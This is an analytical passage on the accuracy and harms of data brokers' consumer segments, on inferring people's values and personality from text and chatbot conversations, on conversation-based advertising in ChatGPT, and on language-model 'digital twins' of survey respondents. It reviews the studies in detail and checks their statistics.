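In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested more than 90 segments from 19 brokers. In the first of their three studies, they asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's advertisement to Australian men aged 25 to 54. The platforms could choose their own data and websites. The researchers then used a Nielsen audience-measurement service, which combines a panel with Facebook data, to check who had seen the advertisement.

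The other two studies tested the brokers' labels alone. The survey company Pureprofile had a panel of people who had reported their age, gender and interests. For four weeks the researchers matched the panel members' cookies, the small files that identify a browser, with those in a marketplace for brokers' data. They then took everyone a broker had marked as male, for instance, and counted how many had told Pureprofile they were male.

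| Segment | Average share who fit the label | Share in the population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–54, reached through ad-buying platforms | 59% | 26.5% | 2.23 |
| Men aged 25–54, brokers' labels alone | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Men | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.78 |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
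| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |

The gender result suggests that an advertiser would do better picking people at random. Only three of the 14 brokers exceeded 50% accuracy. Neumann and colleagues attribute some of the errors to shared devices, because accuracy was lower in households with children (37.2%) than in those without (51.4%).

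Sharing can explain accuracy close to 50%, but it less easily explains accuracy well below that. Another possible reason is that the panel contained more women than men. Neumann and colleagues compared the brokers with the general population, but if 60% of the panel members were women, random selection would find men only 40% of the time. The brokers' average of 42.3% would then be slightly better than chance, though still poor for a product that advertisers pay for.

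The interest segments look much better, but the comparison probably overstates how good they are. Someone counted as interested in travel if they wanted to travel at least once or to read about it, but the population figure of 56% was the share of Australians with a passport, which leaves out the many people without one who would like to travel. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that the population share is hard to define for interests, and say they deliberately chose low figures.

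The platforms' 59% is the strongest result in the brokers' favor, but it doesn't show how much the segments contributed, because a platform could have reached more men just by choosing websites that men visit.

### Did the extra cost pay?

Targeting saves money only if it improves accuracy by a larger factor than it raises the price. The table compares the two, using Neumann and colleagues' average costs and the platforms' 59% accuracy. The last two rows divide the cost by the number of advertisements that reach the intended men.

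| | Display ad | Video ad |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 ads without targeting | $1.67 | $11.98 |
| Cost of 1,000 ads with targeting | $4.20 | $18.90 |
| Cost per man reached without targeting | 0.63¢ | 4.5¢ |
| Cost per man reached with targeting | 0.71¢ | 3.2¢ |

Targeting therefore wasted money on ordinary display ads but saved money on video ads, where the extra charges were small compared with the price of the ad space. The choice of platform could reverse either conclusion. The best platform showed 72% of its ads to the right men, which would have made targeting worthwhile even for display ads. The worst showed them 40%, too few to justify the cost even for video.

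In these figures, an advertisement counts as wasted if someone outside the target group sees it. If some women or older men would also have donated to the charity, the untargeted campaign was better value than it appears in the table.

### Later audits

In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective for reaching the 'right' customers?*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023) looked for the people who decide what computer systems their employers buy. Segments bought from brokers did no better than random selection, partly because the brokers had attached real people's profiles to the wrong online identifiers. The advertiser could have done better with first-party data, which a company collects from its own users and which can now include their conversations with chatbots. Advertising on suitable web pages would also have worked better.

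A larger audit, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), covered 15 brokers in five field tests and found that people with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. People who spend more time online and own more devices leave more data. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, so advertisers cannot count on getting more accurate profiles by switching brokers, although the 2019 results had suggested they could.

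In slides on the same research, Neumann and Tucker suggested that mainly rich people worry about being profiled accurately, and that inaccuracy may matter more to people with low incomes. Bowers's case doesn't quite fit this pattern, since he was comfortably off and the label was wrong.

None of these audits tested a label about personality or values. Such labels are harder to check because a broker can't compare them with a birth certificate. The weak results for age and gender are a reason to doubt these labels too.

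### Labels for illness, debt and belief

One company in the FTC's study had 3,000 segments for nearly every American consumer. The Markup later analyzed a file from Xandr, an advertising platform owned by Microsoft, that listed about 650,000 segments from 93 suppliers. Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher, had found the file on Xandr's public website. The table gives examples from both.

| Subject | FTC, 2014 | The Markup, 2023 |
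|---|---|---|
| Health | Diabetes Interest; Expectant Parent | Depression Medications; Heavy Purchaser – Pregnancy Test Kits |
| Money | Financially Challenged; Modest Wages | Tight Money; Credit Crunched – City Families |
| Ethnicity | African-American Professional; Spanish Speaker | Elite Jewish Urbanites; Hispanic American Suburbs |
| Belief and personality | Bible Lifestyle; Leans Left | Pro Life Supporters; Money Driven; Neuroticism – Easily Deflated |

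Some descriptions attribute values to people based on their circumstances, without any apparent evidence. In describing "Financially Challenged," the broker first mentions low incomes and single parents, then says these people believe they are "better off having what they want today." Someone with little money may believe that, or may have nothing left after paying rent.

The Xandr file dates from May 2021 and names no individuals. Some rows list topics that advertisers want to avoid, such as terrorism. The file shows what companies offered for sale, but not how often anyone bought a segment or whether the people in it matched the label.

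### Harm from right and wrong labels

A correct label can expose what someone wanted to keep private, as can an accurate score from Facebook Likes. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic newsletter, used commercially available location data to link a senior American priest's phone to a gay dating app, and the priest resigned. More accurate data would make this kind of harm easier to inflict. The same label can also have both harmless and harmful uses. The FTC pointed out that a maker of sugar-free food might use "Diabetes Interest" to offer discounts, while an insurer might use it to classify someone as higher risk.

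Someone a broker wrongly labels as poor may see advertisements for expensive loans and never learn that other people get better offers. US law gives people the right to dispute errors in reports used for credit, jobs, insurance or housing, but the FTC noted that this law generally doesn't cover data sold for marketing. Of the five brokers in its study that sold marketing data, only two let people correct it.

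Even seeing the data is difficult. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how one researcher used California's privacy law to request data from 454 registered brokers. About 43% never answered, and only 22 supplied any personal information. Some of the brokers' inferences contradicted each other, and two brokers wrongly suggested that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish. The requests required sending identifying details to hundreds of companies, about 95% of which either never replied or had not previously collected anything about the researcher.

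Access and correction help with wrong labels, but a person with a correct and sensitive label needs the broker to delete it or stop selling it. For *Let My Data Go* (2026), van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues spent about 25 hours sending deletion requests to 322 brokers, and only 97 reported the outcome. They made the requests in an invented person's name, so they couldn't test whether brokers delete real data. Some brokers still replied that they had deleted that person's data.

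Some companies make it hard to find where to opt out. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) reported that Findem had used code to hide its opt-out page from search engines and had not removed the code after committee staff contacted the company.

### Housing advertisements on Facebook

A segment can also discriminate without naming a protected group. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta over housing advertisements on Facebook. One tool in the case, Special Ad Audience, resembled the brokers' camping model. An advertiser supplied a list of people, and the software found other users like them. The department alleged that the software used race, religion and sex to find similar users. The department made a similar allegation about the system that determined which members of an audience saw each advertisement, so a landlord who wanted to reach everyone might still have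 reached mostly one group.

Meta settled the case, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed, and agreed to retire the tool and build a system to reduce the disparities.

The new system compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts who sees it next. Facebook doesn't ask users their race, so the system estimates it from surnames and ZIP codes. These estimates are unreliable for one person, but the errors matter less when the system measures the make-up of a large audience.

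### The law on inferred traits

The special categories of data in the EU's political advertising rules, such as health and sexual orientation, come from the General Data Protection Regulation, which also restricts their use in ordinary commerce. The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) weakened an argument brokers might make, that a shopping record reveals nothing of this kind directly. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* explains that a Lithuanian law required certain people to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and that the authorities published the declarations online. Because a partner's name can indicate someone's sexual orientation, the Court held that publishing such data counted as processing sensitive data, even though the declaration never mentioned orientation.

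In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court added that the restriction applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A broker therefore can't avoid the restriction by showing that a depression segment is full of errors. It is less clear how far the rule extends, because almost any long purchase record might allow someone to guess a person's religion or health, and so might a Schwartz values profile with a high tradition score.

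The EU's Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses these kinds of data. Enforcing the ban requires finding out whether software has inferred a sensitive trait from ordinary data. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that YouTube's auditors relied on a list of permitted targeting options, while Meta's auditors pointed to contracts that made someone else responsible for the data in an advertiser's campaign. Neither check would reveal that a permitted interest was being used as a proxy for an illness.

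American law varies more by state and by the source of the data. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people's right to see their data includes inferences a company has made about them. Federal action by the FTC has focused on location data. In 2024 it ordered InMarket, whose segments included "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy," to stop selling products that target people by their visits to sensitive places.

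In May 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with Kochava, which it had sued in 2022. The company and its subsidiary would have to stop selling sensitive location data unless a person expressly consents and the data is used to provide something that person requested. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Willkie, 2026). A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the order is weaker than earlier ones because it covers fewer kinds of places, doesn't ban the company's own use of sensitive data, and doesn't explicitly prevent the company from keeping data indefinitely. An order about location data also doesn't stop a broker from inferring a pregnancy from purchases.

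California has gone furthest in making deletion practical. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to use a state website to send one deletion request to every registered broker. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August, but they have 45 days to collect each one and another 45 to act on it. In mid-November, van Kempen and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how well the system worked. People elsewhere still have to contact each broker themselves or pay a service to do it.

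### "Anonymized, aggregated and modeled"

The industry defends segments as cheap, useful and about groups. Experian told The Markup that it builds them from "anonymized, aggregated and modeled data" and never shares information about individuals. The FTC accepted that marketing data can help people find products they want and help small businesses find customers. In Neumann and colleagues' study, a purchased segment added an average of $1.33 to the cost of a thousand advertisements, or about an eighth of a cent to each, so an advertiser can tolerate many mistakes.

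Experian's *How accurate third-party data leads the way for advertisers* (2024, updated October 2026) cites an analysis by the data-checking company Truthset that ranks Experian first for accuracy. Buyers need to know how much more accurate a broker's data is than chance, which a ranking of brokers doesn't show.

The defense is reasonable when a company uses a segment to decide where to open a shop or which ZIP codes to send a catalog. It is much weaker once the broker attaches the group's label to a household or a device. An advertiser can withhold an offer from a person's phone without knowing their name, and the low price doesn't account for the harm the mistake does to that person. Bowers's label was not anonymous either, since Food Lion had it on file with his shopping history.

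## Values inferred from writing and chatbot conversations

People's writing often includes their own account of what matters to them, which the addresses, purchases and browsing records that data brokers mostly use rarely contain. In the 2010s IBM sold a service called Personality Insights. Clients submitted a person's emails, posts or other text and received estimated scores for the Big Five traits, twelve needs and five values. The values were the four main regions of Schwartz's circle plus hedonism.

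### IBM's Personality Insights

The early versions used a dictionary that sorted words into groups such as family, work, anger and certainty, and counted how often the writer used words from each group. IBM later switched to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. "Chapel" and "church" get similar numbers, so a model that has learned what one of them suggests about a writer can apply it to the other.

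Both methods learned from people who had supplied their writing and answered a questionnaire. The scores were therefore predictions of questionnaire answers, and any faults in the questionnaire carried over to them. Marketers still used the scores. *How is the Personality tab calculated?*, a help page for Audiense's clients, recommends the company's IBM-based values scores as a way to "improve client acquisition, retention, and engagement."

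IBM stopped new sign-ups for Watson PI on December 1, 2020, and scheduled the remaining accounts for deletion one year later. It had no direct replacement and pointed customers to a service that extracts keywords, sentiment and emotion. In Jones's forum thread *Watson PI Deprecated* (2020), Sean Sodha of IBM explained that Watson PI had been "frozen" for several years. Another customer later wrote that rival products did a better job. IBM thus attributed the closure to neglect and did not concede that the scores were inaccurate.

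### Word counts on Reddit

In *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2014) tested whether word counts reveal values. The four researchers, three of whom worked at IBM, recruited Reddit users to fill in a 21-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire and kept the 799 who had written at least 100 posts or comments. The median user had written about 15,500 words.

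Many of the links between word use and values made sense. People who prioritized conservation swore less, used fewer words of certainty such as "always," and wrote more about their families. People who prioritized self-enhancement wrote more about work. But the strongest correlation between a word category and a value was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variance.

Combining the categories in a regression raised the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.41. Some of that increase is probably due to chance, as in the lifestyle studies of the 1970s. With roughly 50 word categories and 799 people, even categories unrelated to values would produce a correlation of about 0.25.

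A second test used people the model had not seen. Chen and colleagues asked it to say whether each user was above or below the median on a value, and it was right between 55% and 59% of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of *r* lets a model place this share of people in the correct half:

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

A correlation of 0.41 would give 63% accuracy. The accuracy that Chen and colleagues observed corresponds to correlations of only 0.17 to 0.26, although training a model on scores split into two halves, instead of full scores, also loses some information. They concluded that word use could help rank people, for example to find likely volunteers, but could not accurately classify an individual.

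### When the text and the questionnaire disagree

These tests measure accuracy against questionnaire scores. In *Values in Words*, Boyd and colleagues (2015) doubted that the questionnaire was the right standard. They collected language, value scores and reports of behavior from 767 people online, then applied what they had learned to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users. The values people described in their own words differed from those the questionnaire captured, and the language predicted behavior better.

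Part of that advantage may be circular, like Wells's finding that users of ski resorts enjoy skiing. A person who writes about their church has already revealed something about how they spend Sunday. Free text also shows what comes to a writer's mind, not what they would give up for it. Still, Boyd and colleagues give a good reason not to count every disagreement with a questionnaire as an error in the text analysis. Finding out which is right requires a third kind of evidence, such as later behavior, which most tests of language models lack.

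### A month of conversation with a chatbot

A language model can interpret whole sentences, so it can distinguish "I never see my family" from "I see my family every day," which a word-counting program would score similarly. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested whether such a model could infer people's values from casual chats. The 20 participants, aged 20 to 29, came from the researchers' own networks and between them reported 15 cultural identities. Each talked to Day, a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4, in sessions over about three and a half weeks on average. The typical participant sent 159 messages and spent more than three hours talking about work, friends, games and food.

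Day's basic instructions described a curious friend and did not mention values. But before each session another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the earlier chats and wrote Day a strategy for the conversation. One version of Gemini's instructions included a question about the person's "core motivations, fears, values." The chats were therefore less casual than they looked, which should have made it easier to infer the person's values.

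The participants answered Schwartz's 57-question survey, which has three questions for each of 19 values. Each question describes a person ("It is important to her to be wealthy"), and respondents rate how much they resemble that person from 1 to 6. Gemini then read each participant's chats and answered the same questions as if it were that participant, giving a confidence level and supporting evidence for each answer.

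It gave the same answer as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. The second figure sounds good, but on a six-point scale a program that chose its answers at random would come within one point up to half the time. A fairer measure is weighted kappa, which Yun and colleagues also report:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the model's and the person's answers) / (average squared gap if the two sets of answers were paired at random).

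A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the model did no better than random pairing.

| Value | Same answer | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 29% | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46% | 79% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19% | 54% | 0.15 |
| Security of society | 21% | 54% | 0.08 |
| Independent thought | 38% | 75% | 0.01 |
| Average of all 19 values | 30% | 64% | 0.25 |

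For independent thought, the model's scores were within one point of people's own answers three quarters of the time, even though its scores didn't distinguish people who valued it more from those who valued it less. This was probably because most people gave similar, high answers. Across the whole survey, the model tended to overstate how much people valued autonomy and understate how much they valued tradition and power.

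Yun and colleagues also report a correlation of about 0.58 between the model's scores and people's own scores for the 19 values. They don't report how well people's average scores would do as a guess for each person, and this comparison is needed because most people rank some values in a similar order. Few, for example, put power over others above the welfare of their family. If this shared order accounted for a third of the variation among a typical person's 19 scores, the average profile would correlate with that person's answers at √(1/3), or about 0.58, without any use of their chats.

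Participants saw two unlabeled charts of their values, one based on their survey answers and one that a model inferred from their chats. Of the 20 participants, 15 preferred the survey chart. Some of the five who preferred the model's chart had good reasons. One had misread several survey questions, and another thought Korean respondents tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

### Mistaking silence for indifference

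Many of the model's errors involved subjects that had never come up. It gave one man a 2 for wanting his country to be secure and stable, on the grounds that he didn't think about it, but he had given himself a 5. It gave another man a 2 for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. He had also given himself a 5, and he called the model's argument "super forced."

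*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used the language model Gemma 3 to analyze people's messages to friends, relatives and colleagues on services such as WhatsApp and Discord. For each conversation, the model rated how strongly the person expressed each of Schwartz's ten values, from 1 to 5, or chose "No data." In early trials without that option, models gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed.

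The system then averaged the ratings, giving more weight to revealing conversations:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight/100) × confidence/100.

The model supplied the insight and confidence scores, both from 0 to 100. Suppose a long talk about a career has an insight score of 100, a confidence of 80 and an achievement rating of 5, while a quick exchange about lunch has an insight score of 0, a confidence of 50 and a rating of 1. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.1, so the weighted average is 4.6, compared with an unweighted average of 3. The weighting helps only if the model's confidence is lower when its ratings are less accurate. In Yun and colleagues' study, Gemini rated one woman 6 on how much she cared about never being shamed, with 95% confidence, but she had rated herself 3.

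Koo and colleagues kept a separate profile for each relationship, because people may stress different values with a parent than with a colleague. They tested this on 79 chat histories from 18 people. Matching a single new conversation to the profiles identified the correct relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing. Subject matter may explain part of the gain, since people talk about work with colleagues, which leads them to talk about achievement.

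Before seeing any results, the participants had also said in which relationships they showed more of a given value. Excluding neutral answers, the system's results matched theirs on the direction of the difference 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But Koo and colleagues asked only about the largest differences the system had found for each person, which should be the easiest to get right. If the values people express vary this much between relationships, a chatbot that sees only its own conversations with someone will have a partial record however long they talk. One of Yun and colleagues' participants said that a listener who hears only about her job will form an impression only of her job.

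### Does being convinced by a profile show that it is accurate?

By the end of Yun and colleagues' study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. People also readily accept descriptions of themselves that would fit almost anyone, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In a demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave students a personality test and then gave them all the same sketch, presented as an individual result. It said, for example, that they tended to be critical of themselves and had unused abilities. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

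Recent ratings of AI profiles are no higher than those Forer's students gave a personality sketch that was identical for all of them. Yun and colleagues' participants gave an average of 3.95 out of 5 when asked whether a map of their conversation topics accurately represented their values. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), participants rated a chatbot's assessment of their personality at about 4 out of 5. They rated a standard questionnaire's assessment about the same, even though the two disagreed considerably. Such ratings show only that people find a profile acceptable.

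Yun and colleagues tested the profiles against alternatives by having a model answer five questions about life and society on each participant's behalf, in four versions. Participants rated each answer, without knowing its source, from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"). The average ratings were as follows.

| What the model worked from | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
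| The participant's survey scores for 19 values | 73% |
| Randomly chosen value scores | 51% |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 35% |

The random version shows the Barnum effect. It contained nothing about the participant but still scored in the middle of the scale, and some people explained that it was "nice" or general enough to fit any values. The version based on chats did much better, so participants were not just accepting anything plausible. But it copied their phrasing and mentioned details such as a fear of heights, which could make an answer sound right even if it got their values wrong. The survey version had no such details and scored nearly as well, which is better evidence that people recognize their own values. A stricter test would have replaced the random values with those of an average 23-year-old.

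Explanations can also change the answer a researcher is trying to check. The man who had rated national security at 5 read the model's reasoning and decided its score of 2 was "really true." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the argument was fluent. Yun and colleagues treat this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment over one's own. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking people for their views before showing them the profile, as Koo and colleagues did.

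### Compared with guessing the average

Researchers have tested language models on personality traits more often than on values. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, used transcripts of interviews with 518 adults, each with about 15 minutes of speech. They prompted GPT-4.1 Mini, trained smaller models for the task, and converted the transcripts to embeddings. For every method, the correlation between predictions and people's Big Five scores was below 0.26. Asking GPT-4.1 Mini to reason step by step barely helped.

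*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 for a chatbot that conducted the conversation itself, and cites correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 for a model reading Facebook posts. Unlike a model reading a transcript, a chatbot can ask a follow-up question when an answer is ambiguous.

The table compares these results with those from assuming that everyone is average. It uses the same formulas that showed why Kogan's spread-out scores did worse than using no scores.

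| Source of the prediction | Correlation | Squared error if predictions stay cautiously near the average | Squared error if predictions vary as much as real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview transcripts, best prompted result | 0.25 | 6% lower | 50% higher |
| Facebook posts | 0.29 to 0.33 | 8% to 11% lower | 34% to 42% higher |
| Chatbot's own interview, weakest trait | 0.38 | 14% lower | 24% higher |
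| Chatbot's own interview, strongest trait | 0.58 | 34% lower | 16% lower |

Language models asked for a score do not always predict cautiously. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports that when one of Meta's Llama models predicted people's answers about whether they were lazy, on a scale from 1 to 5, it was off by an average of 2.1 points, while guessing 3 every time would never be off by more than 2.

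Some of the weakness in the interview studies comes from their questionnaire, which has only two questions for each trait. The studies also used models well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But no model can recover a value from a conversation that contains no trace of it. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) infers personality profiles from public chatbot logs but warns against treating the profiles as reliable assessments of any individual.

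Demographic traits are easier to infer. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) analyzed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A model's guesses scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, all well above simple baselines. The first 5% of a history contained most of the information about country and gender.

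The errors followed a pattern. The model took half of the women for men and about half of the Pakistanis for people from elsewhere, often Americans or Britons, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Removing personal details from the logs did not remove the pattern. A value profile built from chats could go wrong in the same way if a model first guesses that someone is a young American man and then assigns them the values it associates with that group. As with Facebook Likes, a fair test would measure how much the chats improve a prediction based on the person's real age, gender and country.

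### Advertising based on conversations

Chatbot companies have begun selling advertisements targeted using people's conversations. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they saw on its apps. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, politics, health or sexual orientation to target advertisements.

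In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements for American users of ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription, Go. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and to past chats. The advertisements are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI says they do not influence those answers. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that advertisers receive total views and clicks but no chats, memories or personal details.

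OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, mentions "select signals from a user's broader ChatGPT experience" when personalization is on. It is unclear from this phrase whether those signals include inferred values. OpenAI wouldn't need to record how much a user values tradition or achievement, because software can learn directly which conversations tend to precede a click. Users would then have no label to inspect, even if the system had in effect learned to treat religious people differently.

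Users have several controls:

| What a user wants to do | What ChatGPT offers |
|---|---|
| See the data | A history of advertisements shown, a list of inferred interests, and a reason for each advertisement |
| Remove the data | Deletion of advertising history and interests, separately from chats |
| Keep past chats and memories out of it | A separate switch |
| Refuse personalization | A switch that limits targeting to the current chat and a few details such as general location and device type |
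| Avoid advertisements | A more expensive subscription, or fewer free messages a day |

These controls go further than most data brokers' do, but they are better suited to deleting information than correcting it. Search Engine Land describes the list of interests as preferences inferred from how users respond to advertisements, so it may not show what the system has inferred from their chats. Opting out of personalization doesn't stop ChatGPT from using the current conversation, which may be about a divorce or a debt. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

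A fuller display is technically possible. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) presents a tool that reads up to 100 of a person's recent ChatGPT conversations and shows them what a model infers about them, in six categories. Seeing the inferences may not be enough to make people comfortable with how a company uses them. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a survey in which 300 American ChatGPT users judged whether it was appropriate to share chat histories in various situations. Their answers depended heavily on who would receive the chats and for what purpose. Consent and anonymization made sharing more acceptable but did not fully offset objections to the recipient and purpose. Similarly, most of Yun and colleagues' participants did not feel uneasy about seeing the study's AI analyze their conversations, but 17 of the 20 were concerned about companies using the technology to build value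 profiles.

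## Language-model copies of survey respondents

A company that wants to know how a customer would react to something new can ask a language model to answer as that customer, instead of building a value profile. Marketing researchers give the model one person's survey answers or interview transcript, then ask it new questions. They call the result a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists ten firms that sell customer research based on simulated respondents.

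### How to build a twin

Toubia and colleagues published the data for language-model twins of 2,058 Americans, so other researchers can check how well the twins work. In early 2025, the team asked each person 500 questions over four sessions that took nearly two and a half hours in total. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money, and a few scales measured values, such as concern for the environment.

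The researchers set aside 88 of the questions, which came from classic experiments on decision-making and a survey about buying 40 products at given prices. They put each person's other questions and answers into one long text. They gave this text to a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, told it to answer the 88 questions as that person would, and compared its answers with the person's own. In the last session, the researchers asked people the same 88 questions again to see how consistent their answers were.

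Every member of a segment gets the same prediction. If 30% of thrifty shoppers buy refill packs of detergent, an analyst who knows only that a shopper is thrifty has to put the chance that they buy one at 30%. A language-model copy of the same shopper can also take into account that they have a small kitchen or dislike plastic. It can even answer a question that no customer has been asked, because the model uses what it learned about people from its training text and doesn't need survey data linking thrift to refill packs.

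This makes a twin flexible but hard to check. A hierarchical Bayes model combines a person's answers with a population average in proportions that an analyst can calculate. A twin similarly combines the person's answers with the model's general expectations about people, but nobody sets the proportions or can look them up.

### How 68% becomes 85%

The best-known accuracy figure for twins comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives, work and opinions. A language model, GPT-4o, then read each transcript and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as that person. It chose the person's own answer 68.85% of the time. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25%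 of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported an accuracy of 85%. In round numbers,

68% / 80% = 85%.

Dividing the model's accuracy by the respondents' own consistency is reasonable, because a model shouldn't be fully penalized for missing an answer that the person changes from one week to the next. The calculation resembles the correction for attenuation and has the same drawback. A company that uses the twin gets the uncorrected answers, and 32 in every 100 of them are wrong, rather than the 15 that the corrected score suggests.

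A twin could also match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Suppose someone would say yes to a question 89% of the time. Their answers on two occasions would agree about 80% of the time (0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11), but a twin that always said yes would be right 89% of the time. Measured against that 89%, a twin with 68% agreement reaches only 76% of the possible accuracy (0.68 / 0.89).

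The ratio also gives credit for answers that require no knowledge of the person. The table shows this for Toubia and colleagues' twins. The study's accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses on numerical questions, so even random answers score quite high.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Divided by people's consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 59.2% | 72% |
| Digital twins | 71.7% | 88% |
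| The same people, asked again | 81.7% | 100% |

A score of 88% sounds close to perfect until one learns that random answers would score 72%. A more informative figure is the share of the available improvement that the twins achieved:

(twins − baseline) / (people's consistency − baseline) = (71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) = 56%.

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. A stricter test compares a twin with a model given only the person's demographics, or no information about them.

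### What 500 answers added

Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, ran this test on a large scale in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, politics and hiring by algorithm. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4.1, giving it different amounts of information about each person.

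| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a participant's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the scale. Adding answers from hours of questions to 14 demographic facts did not detectably improve accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which measures whether participants who gave higher answers had twins who did too. But the correlation was only 0.197, which is weak and within the range that Wells found for lifestyle questionnaires in 1975. Inconsistency in the participants' own answers explains little of this weakness, since even if those answers had a reliability of only 0.6, correcting for it would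 raise the correlation to about 0.25.

Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, so it is off by one point each time. Their twins' predictions are 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. The right order is enough for an advertiser, as with the scores Kogan sold, but an assistant acting for one of these people needs that person's actual rating.

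The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.132 away from the answer of a model given only the person's demographics and 0.252 away from the person's own, so the twins were closer to demographic stereotypes than to the people they were supposed to copy.

Some of the twins' errors came from being too sensible. One question in Toubia and colleagues' data described a flu that would kill 10% of the people who caught it and a vaccine that prevented it but would itself kill 5%. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. A refusal could reflect a reasoning error or a strongly held view that causing a death is worse than allowing one, and a twin that simply picks the lower death rate misses both.

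### Right about the population, wrong about the person

Matching a population's total and predicting its members' answers are different tasks, and doing better at one can mean doing worse at the other. Suppose that 60 out of 100 customers would like a new flavor of yogurt. If a model answers yes for 60 twins chosen at random, the total will be exactly right, but only about 52 of the twins will agree with the customers they copy. If it answers yes for all 100, 60 twins will agree with their customers, but the total will be too high by 40.

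The same conflict affects how much the answers should vary. Twins need to vary as much as people do to look like a real population, but predictions with a correlation of 0.2 should vary only a fifth as much to minimize the squared error for individuals. The narrow range that Peng and colleagues count as a distortion is therefore a fault in a simulated survey, but not necessarily in a prediction about a single customer.

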